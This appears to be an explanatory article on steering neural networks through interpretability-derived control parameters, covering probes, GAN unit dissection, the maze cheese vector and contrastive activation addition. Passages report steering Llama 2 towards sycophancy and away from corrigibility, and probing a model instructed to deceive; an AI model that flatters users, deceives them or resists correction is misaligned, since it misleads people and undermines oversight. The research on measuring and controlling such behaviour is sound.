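# Steering neural networks with control parameters derived from interpretability

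## What a control parameter is and how its meaning is established

A control parameter is any number that a person can set to change an internal quantity of a trained neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, but doesn't label the intermediate results. Interpretability is the research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. Researchers may find, for example, that a certain pattern of numbers appears whenever the text is in Chinese. They can then write that pattern into the network and check whether it produces Chinese. The number that sets how strongly the pattern is written in is a control parameter.

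Most people who want to change a language model's behavior either write a prompt, which changes the input, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with steering, which changes a network's intermediate results while it runs. Steering leaves the weights alone, so setting the control parameter back to zero restores the original model.

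A control parameter derived from interpretability comes with a claim about what a quantity inside the model represents, such as politeness. Prompting and fine-tuning need no such claim. A developer can fine-tune a model to be more polite without knowing where it represents politeness, or whether it does so in any particular place. The claim behind a control parameter also implies a prediction, in this case that increasing the quantity will make the output more polite. The prediction can come true even if the claim is wrong. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering can give a misleading sense of understanding, because a change in behaviour does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning behind it.

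### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. It first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

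Each part of a layer adds its output to its input. If x is the list of numbers at a position, the layer computes x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′), and passes x″ to the next layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update in this form, which leaves out a rescaling step. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and adds to.

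An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In steering work, it is usually the state of the residual stream at one position. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and, at each layer, 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million numbers in Llama's residual stream across all layers. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer.

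Elhage and colleagues point out two properties of the stream that matter for control. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a change made at layer 10 can reach every layer after it. Second, rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically, so an individual coordinate, such as the 1,000th number in the list, need not mean anything by itself. This is one reason researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that combines all 4,096 coordinates in set proportions.

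### Three operations on a direction

The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length 1 is h·v, computed by multiplying h and v coordinate by coordinate and summing the results. It measures how far h extends along v. If v represents a concept, the projection measures how much of that concept is present.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. There are three basic things to do with v:

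- Add it, multiplied by a strength α. With α = 3, h + 3v = (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises from 2 to 5.
- Set the projection to a chosen value c, by adding (c − h·v)v. With c = 5 this also gives (3.8, 3.4), because the gap to close happens to be 3.
- Remove the direction, by subtracting (h·v)v. This gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

Addition and setting give the same result for this h, but different results for h = (4, 2), whose projection is 4.

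| Operation | (2, 1) becomes | New projection | (4, 2) becomes | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (5.8, 4.4) | 7 |
| Set the projection to 5 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 |
| Remove v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between inputs. Setting the projection, also known as clamping, erases those differences along v. None of the operations changes the part of h perpendicular to v, but they may still affect more than the intended behavior, because later layers do not have to process v separately from other directions.

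The zero point also needs care. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) subtracts a constant offset from the activation before measuring the projection. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) looks for a direction that separates two languages and subtracts the average activation over sentences in both. Removing the component along that direction therefore leaves the projection at the average of the two languages, which does not represent an absence of language.

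Strengths are also hard to compare because typical activations differ in length between layers and models. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. By that measure, the steering in the toy example is very strong, since it adds a vector of length 3 to an activation of length 2.24.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Where it holds, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activation changes the amount.

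*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Known exceptions count against the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features that are directions. The survey therefore proposes that every claim of linear representation specify the model, layer, concept and data it applies to.

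How accurately a classifier can read information from a network's activations can depend greatly on how researchers define the concept. In one experiment, researchers used a linear classifier to read the state of the board from the activations of a network trained to continue games of Othello. The classifier was right 62–75% of the time when it labeled the piece on a square as black or white. When the researchers redefined the categories as "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy reached 99%. The activations already contained the information, but the original categories did not capture it well.

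### Reading a direction and acting through it

Two kinds of evidence can support the label on a direction, and they are easily confused. A direction can be *read* if its projection correlates with the concept, which researchers usually test with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. A direction *acts* if changing it changes the output as the concept predicts. A direction that can be read may not act, because later layers may not use much of the information in an activation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but does not influence the output.

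Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answer in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. They used a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the activations while the model, instructed to deceive, answers "True" or "False" to factual statements. They broke the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions. They then ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets flipped 6% when only the probe weighted the features heavily and 1% when the features were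 chosen at random.

Even the features that affected the output did not have the effect that a label like "honesty" suggests. Across 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" 4 times, and the answers became no more accurate. This result comes from one probe in one model, but it shows that a probe can read a property well without identifying the parts of the model that drive the output.

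A direction can also read a concept accurately but steer it poorly. Karlekar and colleagues looked for the direction that marks a subject as singular or plural in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In their training sentences, singular subjects almost always appeared in simple constructions and plural ones in complicated constructions, so a direction could predict number by tracking complexity. At layer 10, two standard methods produced directions that each read number with about 93% accuracy on similar sentences. After an intervention along the direction from a trained classifier, the verb form that fitted the original subject was still about 19 times as likely as the other form. After an intervention along the difference in means (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it), it was only 1.7 times as likely.

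The researchers then reversed the link between number and complexity in the test sentences. The difference in means now identified number correctly in only 6% of cases, which suggests that it had largely been tracking complexity. Yet it steered better than any other method tested, making the other verb form about three times as likely as the original. A direction can evidently change the behaviour associated with a concept even when it measures the concept poorly.

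### Four questions for any control parameter

Results like these leave several points to settle before anyone can call the meaning of a control parameter established:

1. Which finding gave the parameter its meaning?
2. What did the researchers predict before they changed it?
3. What did they measure, and against which control?
4. What else changed?

Srivastav's language experiment answers all four questions fairly directly. Srivastav established the parameter's meaning by reading activations, choosing from the main axes along which they vary the one that best separated sentences in one language from their translations in another. If that axis governs the choice of language, pushing along it should switch the output language. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push at layer 18 of five times the average gap between English and Chinese sentences raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost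 none to 99.4%. A push of equal size in a random direction produced 2.7%. Pushing along the axis toward English instead lowered the share to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. Moderate steering could preserve the meaning of the answer, but strong pushes in late layers often had the side effect of making the text repetitive or broken.

The comparison with a random direction is necessary because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. If a model answers yes-or-no questions, simply damaging it will flip some of the answers, and a researcher who expected flips could take the damage for success. The random direction has to be of equal size because bigger pushes do more damage whatever their meaning. It makes a good comparison because, in a space of many dimensions, it has almost nothing to do with the direction under study. With 2,048 dimensions, as in Qwen 3.5-2B,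 a random vector typically has a projection of about 1/√2048, or 2% of its length, on any given axis. The control thus keeps the disturbance and drops nearly all of the supposed meaning. (In the two-dimensional example above it would be useless, since a random direction would often lie close to v.)

A random direction is still a weak baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that this alone may explain some of the difference between a meaningful direction and a uniformly random one, and proposes random mixtures of real activations as a fairer baseline. The choice of control can change the conclusion. In one experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector extracted for a particular word task had an effect of 0.82 in a Llama model, and none of four comparison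 directions of equal size exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector scored 0.54, above a random direction at 0.18 but below three non-random comparison directions, which scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

A direction can also outperform random directions and still be mislabelled. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Steering moved four models towards the intended judgement by 4.63 more than random directions did, on a log-likelihood scale. The researchers then changed the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, but kept the same directions. Steering still moved the models towards the letter that had originally marked the target, by 3.00, while the effect towards the target's meaning was −0.33. Much of the apparent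 control over judgements about norms was therefore control over the answer letter. The effect did follow the meaning on a different set of moral judgements, so the problem is not inherent to the method, but only a test of this kind would show whether a given direction controls the letter or the meaning.

A prediction has to come before the test, so someone who tries every layer and strength and reports the best combination has not predicted anything. Raj chose the layer and strength for seven behaviours in four models on one set of data, froze them, and tested them on fresh data. The behavioural effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Side effects were harder to limit. When a loss of up to one percentage point was allowed on three tests of general ability, only 37.5% of the frozen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on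 fresh questions. When three points were allowed, 72.7% did. Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be noise, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit. Settings that passed all three tests could still damage abilities that the tests did not cover.

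## Object units in image generators and goal channels in a maze-solving network

Some early work on control parameters used image generators and a small maze-solving network. The effect of an intervention is easy to see in both, such as whether a tree disappears from a picture or whether an agent in a maze turns towards the target.

### Labelling units by what they overlap

In 2018 many of the most realistic image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image through a series of layers, each of which outputs a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid is called a unit, and positions in it correspond roughly to positions in the image. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether individual units represent objects. They examined generators that had each learned a single type of scene, such as churches,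 kitchens or conference rooms.

To label a unit, the researchers enlarged its grid to the size of the image and marked every pixel where the value exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network marked the pixels that showed a tree, a table or one of several hundred other things. The researchers measured the match between the two areas by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a unit's area has 100 pixels, trees cover 120, and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60/160, or 0.375. They gave the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU over many images.

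One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewing angle. Matches as weak as 0.05 also counted. To check the labels, the researchers showed people the images that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. People agreed on a word for 201 units. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. One of the five rejected labels was for a unit that people had called "sofa" after seeing its 20 strongest images, but over 1,000 images the unit mostly marked ceilings.

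### Switching units off and on

A good overlap shows that a unit's activity tracks an object, but not that the unit helps produce it. To test this, Bau and colleagues held groups of units at zero, or at their average value where the object is present, and compared how much of the object appeared in the image. Most objects depended on several units, so they used an optimisation procedure to find the most effective group, starting from the units with the best overlap, and kept the top 20 of 512. Because the search selected units for their effect, a strong effect is less surprising than if the units had been chosen by label alone, although the same 20 units had to work across 1,000 random images.

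In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the pixels that showed people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms, where nearly every training image probably had one. The researchers suspect that objects are hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires them.

The best-controlled result concerns visual flaws. A person took about ten minutes to pick out 20 units whose highest-activation images looked distorted. If those units cause the distortion, switching them off should make the images more realistic. Switching them off cut the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time,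 compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

### A door only where a door fits

The researchers then tried to add doors to pictures of churches. They set the same 20 door units to the same values at a single position in the grid, and moved that position around the image. A door appeared when the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, orientation and material suited the wall. Nothing recognisable appeared when the position was in the sky or on a tree.

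The intervention was identical in every case, so the difference must come from the rest of the activation and from how later layers process it. The researchers traced the change through the network and found that it grew over the following layers, peaked at the twelfth, and had a larger effect near buildings than near trees and sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppressed the door.

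The label "door" was correct for these units, and they did produce doors, but that wasn't enough to predict how a given setting would change a given image. A prediction also requires knowing where the parameter works, which depends on both the unit and its surroundings, and the overlap scores don't measure the surroundings.

### Naming a direction after seeing what it does

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found controls for image generators without using labels. StyleGAN, the main generator they used, converts its random input into a list of 512 numbers, called w, that controls every layer of image synthesis. The researchers sampled a million values of w and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the samples vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They gave each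 component a slider that set how much of it to add to w. A person then moved each slider, looked at how the images changed, and named the component.

The components have structure that random directions lack. When the researchers fixed the first eight components for a picture of a cat and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed roughly the same and the appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions and randomising the rest changed almost everything. But many components changed several attributes at once, such as the second, which changed both head rotation and gender in portraits. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a cleaner rotation.

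Naming an edit after seeing its effect is weaker evidence than predicting the effect, because the name was chosen to fit the images. There were also many edits to choose from. The face generator's 18 layers give 171 contiguous ranges, so 512 components allow about 87,500 different edits. Someone browsing these will find some that seem to change "hair colour" on the faces shown, even if few would do so on other faces.

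Applying a slider to new images tests whether its name is accurate, and Härkönen and colleagues report the results for several of theirs. Head rotation worked on every head they tried. "Wrinkles" aged adult faces but had almost no effect on a child's. "Makeup" did little to male faces. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The researchers attribute such side effects to the training photographs, where sporty cars probably tend to appear on open roads. As with the doors, the generator did not produce some combinations at any setting.

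The usable range also varied by component. For the first ten or so, images became unrealistic beyond about two standard deviations in either direction, while a later component, which controlled face roundness, worked up to 20. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes GANSpace's directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, and replaces them with a newer set of named sliders.

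### The same approach in diffusion transformers

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in one or more steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach of GAN Dissection to these models in *D-Scope*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two diffusion models and collected the 64 image patches that most activated each feature. A separate model that represents images and text in a shared space then compared these patches with a request such as "red dress". The best-matching feature supplied the steering vector, which the researchers added only at positions inside the dress.

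The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. Xu and colleagues measured how much steering improved the match between the target region and the request. For reference, they also steered with a vector computed from the difference between the original image's activations and those of an image generated with the desired change. On one generator, steering with a single feature from the best of 15 autoencoders achieved 86% of the reference vector's improvement, and the average over all 15 was 79%.

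Those figures are probably too high to use as predictions. For every image, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest score. The same model chose the feature and computed the score, so a feature could score well by matching that model's representation of "red dress". The main results don't include a comparison with a random direction of equal size.

Steering also changed the image outside the dress, even though the researchers had not edited the activations there. The best autoencoder's features changed this area slightly more than the reference vector did (a perceptual distance of 0.166 against 0.147). A better method of choosing features consistently improved the target effect but did not consistently reduce this side effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its direction writes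 back into the model. In one example, doubling the steering strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match.

### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves through a maze by choosing to go up, down, left or right, or to stay. During training, it received a reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork in the path to the cheese, correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

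About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 in total. The researchers visually inspected the channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. If these channels matter because they carry the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from another maze should have little effect if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and a much larger effect if it isn't. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it 11% of the time, so the channels probably carry other information too.

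The researchers next tried to write a location into the network. They set a single number in channel 55, at the grid position for a chosen square, to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to that region and ignored the real cheese.

To measure success over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed the probability that the network assigned to each correct move on the direct path to it. The score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which makes long and short paths comparable. On 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit of +1.0 to all 11 channels. These scores are averages per move, so the chance of completing a path without a mistake falls with its length. For a ten-step path, it would be 1.3% for an agent with a 0.647 chance of making each correct move and 2.6% for one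 with a 0.695 chance.

The edit was less likely to send the agent to squares further from its usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right. It raised the odds of reaching a square at every distance, but those odds started lower for squares further from the route. Moving the actual cheese to a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found. Context limits this parameter much as it limits the door units, because the network's tendency to head for the corner makes the edit less effective for targets far from the route.

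In a second intervention on the same network, the researchers subtracted the activation in a maze without cheese from the activation in the same maze with it, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so, as it should have if the vector represented how strongly the network pursues cheese. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results fit the label "there is cheese here" better than a general drive towards cheese. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, and others also used vectors of this kind on language models in 2023.

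### One number for the strength of an image edit

The door units had a fixed "on" value, but users of image software usually want a slider that changes the effect gradually. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) provides a single strength setting between 0 and 1 for both language and diffusion models, based on a map from one set of activations to another. Many later sliders are learned through training rather than based on an interpretability finding.

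Wu and Summa (*SteeringDiffusion*, 2026) froze the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a small module on about 250 pictures in one artistic style. The module turns the prompt into a short code that rescales and shifts activations, mainly in the late steps that determine texture. A single number, s, multiplies the whole adjustment.

They measured the result with CLIP, a model that converts images into vectors, which can be compared. Content preservation is the similarity between the steered and unsteered images. Style shift is the increase in similarity to the average of reference pictures in the style. In each of four styles, style shift rose and content preservation fell with every increase in s (rank correlations of +1 and −1).

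A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in s increased the style. It doesn't mean that equal increases had equal effects, and for Art Nouveau they did not:

| Strength s | Content preservation | Style shift | Increase in style shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.0240 | 0.0115 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.0449 | 0.0209 |

The last step changed the style nearly twice as much as the one before. A competing slider, which scales a small set of extra trained weights (a LoRA), reversed direction at high settings. The reversal counts appear to describe averages, since there are only six steps per style, and an average can rise steadily while individual images jump or go backwards. Wu and Summa tested only artistic style and did not ask people to judge the images. CLIP may also be too coarse to measure these changes. Zarei, Nag and colleagues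 (2026) say in *SliderEdit++* that similarity scores between images and text often miss small differences in the strength of an edit, so they use vision-language models to compare neighbouring images instead.

Researchers define a well-behaved slider in several ways. *FlowSlider* (2026) measures the share of steps on which neither the match to the prompt nor the distance from the original image falls. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) found that users preferred sliders that changed the image at a more consistent rate. Zarei and colleagues multiply their smoothness score by the strength of the final edit, because a slider that does nothing would otherwise score as perfectly smooth.

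In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) compared seven sliders on 300 edits. They found ranges where moving the slider changed nothing, sudden jumps, and reversals where moving it forward undid part of the edit. They wanted the perceptual distance from the original image to grow in proportion to the slider value. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by their average, which is 0 for a perfectly even slider. The existing methods scored between 0.675 and 1.377. Their own method, which they trained towards even steps, scored 0.652, so its steps were still far from equal. Viewers preferred it in about 83% of comparisons.

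Whether a slider counts as monotonic can depend on the measure. Adobe's Firefly Tune did best of the seven when a vision-language model judged the progress of the edit, and worst on perceptual distance. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues also tried to repair existing sliders by respacing their settings so that each step would produce a similar change. For SliderEdit, the predecessor of SliderEdit++, this lowered unevenness from 1.199 to 0.874 but made the reversals 34% worse, because the new settings clustered where the image changed fastest, which was also where it reversed.

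## Behaviour vectors from contrasted prompts, and forecasts of when they work

Researchers build vectors for a language model's behaviour much as they build the cheese vector, from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the behaviour is present. The standard method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, whereas an earlier method from 2023 used a single pair.

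### The recipe, with sycophancy as the example

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. The researchers made a vector for it in four steps:

1. They collected 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which panders to the user. In one question, a devout Sikh asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. Option A is that living by Sikh scripture is essential to spiritual fulfilment, and option B is that Sikhism is one path among several.
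2. They turned each question into two prompts that are identical except for the last letter. One ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative.
3. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the activation at the answer letter in one layer, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The average of these differences is the steering vector.
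4. While the model answered a new question, they added the vector, multiplied by a strength α, at every position after the user's prompt.

If pᵢ is the i-th of n questions, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the two letters, and a(p, c) is the activation at the letter in the chosen layer, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

and steering replaces each activation h with h + αv. The formula is called the difference in means because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other.

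The activation at a single answer letter probably contains some of the information needed to write a sycophantic explanation, because when a prompt ends with an answer already chosen, Llama 2 usually goes on to justify that answer. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's removes much of what the two prompts share, such as the topic of the question.

The effect of the answer letters cancels only if "A" and "B" mark the sycophantic answer equally often. Let s be the part of each pair's activation difference due to sycophancy, and d the activations for "A" minus those for "B". Pairs in which A is sycophantic give s + d, pairs in which B is sycophantic give s − d, and equal numbers of both average to s. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on social norms, each judgement always had the same letter, so d did not cancel.

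### Early results in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at strength 2 and warned about sugar and fat at strength −2. Another vector targeted corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and changes from humans. In the 13B model, it raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on multiple-choice questions from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at strength −1.

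Results for two other behaviours depended on the kind of test. GPT-4 rated free-text answers from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. These are the averages for the 7B model:

| Behaviour and test | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, free text (0–10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice (probability) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal, free text (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
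| Refusal, multiple choice (probability) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Adding the sycophancy vector made free-text answers more sycophantic, but it made the model less likely to choose the sycophantic option on multiple-choice questions, the format used to derive the vector. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions and none on free text. With only 50 questions per test, the smaller differences may be noise. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing effects on the same multiple-choice questions, which probably inflates those results somewhat.

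### Inputs on which a vector works backwards

An average can also hide opposite effects on different inputs. If a vector moves 60 of 100 inputs by 2 in the intended direction and the other 40 by 1 in the opposite direction, the average effect is still 0.8 in the intended direction.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such reversals in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied the recipe to 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the target answer's lead, which is its score minus the other answer's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The line's slope, which they call steerability, is the average gain in lead per unit of strength.

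Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. When the slope is negative, turning the control up weakens the behaviour it is meant to strengthen, although the model may only become less confident in the target without changing its answer.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The vectors often worked better when the target answer was a particular letter, or "Yes" instead of "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Balancing can remove the letter from the vector, but the model's response to the vector evidently still depends on the letter. This bias explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

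Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point to another weakness of the recipe. Adding a vector at the same strength preserves the differences between inputs, so two inputs can still end up at quite different levels of the behaviour.

Some datasets steered well in both models and others in neither (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, researchers should be able to forecast from the data whether a vector will work.

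### Forecasts from the training activations

The recipe produces a vector from any set of pairs, even if their differences have little in common. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second coordinates cancel. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the average.

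In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether this agreement predicts successful steering. The thesis extends a short paper with the same main findings, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). Braun built vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

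Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals. Even in the most steerable datasets, the steering vector was only a rough summary of the prompt pairs, since a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector. In the least steerable datasets, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

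Braun's second forecast uses the separation between the two classes of activations, those with the target answer and those with the other. It projects both classes onto the steering vector and computes

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances)

A d′ of 4 means the class averages are four standard deviations apart, so the classes hardly overlap, whereas at 0.5 they overlap heavily. Higher values were also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

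The direction of projection matters because a trained classifier could separate the two classes almost completely even in datasets that produced poor steering. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always find a direction that separates the classes, whatever the labels mean.

Braun added the vectors at their natural length, which may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. Differences that point in similar directions produce a longer vector, and a longer vector changes the activations more at the same steering strength. The link with reversals is harder to explain by length, because a larger change in the same direction should not by itself alter whether an input moves towards the behaviour or away from it.

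Agreement also stops being a useful guide when people try to increase it. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. These instructions made the differences agree much more closely, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions. But the vectors did not steer better on average, and with every kind of prompt, they shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. Agreement seems useful for predicting which behaviours are easy to steer when the prompts are all of one kind, but not for choosing which kind of prompt to use.

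Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested similar forecasts more broadly in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best forecast was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed either differences between datasets or differences between layers, so the forecast reflects more than how easy a dataset is or how good a layer is.

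To see why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations by mixing a known "true" direction with other directions as noise. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was only weakly related to the number of noise directions active at once, and unrelated to how similar the directions were to one another. A low ratio may therefore mean that the difference in means has missed the right direction. But the artificial data were built to contain such a direction, and a real model may not have one for every behaviour.

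### Whether the model's output step can read the concept

Even when a direction separates two classes cleanly, steering along it may not change the model's behaviour. Walsh and Barkett's *Representation Without Control* gives an example. In studies of gambling, people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled loss. Walsh and Barkett asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, represents this difference and uses it. They computed a difference in means at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a settled outcome and the other an open one. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled prompt had the higher projection onto this direction.

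They then added the direction while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. The median change in both was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 when they pushed towards "open", so the sign of the push made no clear difference. The vector had ordered nine pairs in ten correctly, but it gave them no usable control over the model's risk-taking at the one layer and position they tried. Another setting might have worked.

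In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a forecast that takes the output into account. Billa applies the model's output step, which scores every token, to the activation at an intermediate layer, and checks whether the highest-scoring token is the right answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". The layer's linear accessibility, or A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is right. Measuring it requires no training or steering.

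A_lin relies on the output step being roughly linear, so the scores for h + v are close to the scores for h plus the scores for v. If v by itself gives a high score to the target token, adding v to h should make that token more likely. If v gives high scores to unrelated tokens, the effect will be hard to predict.

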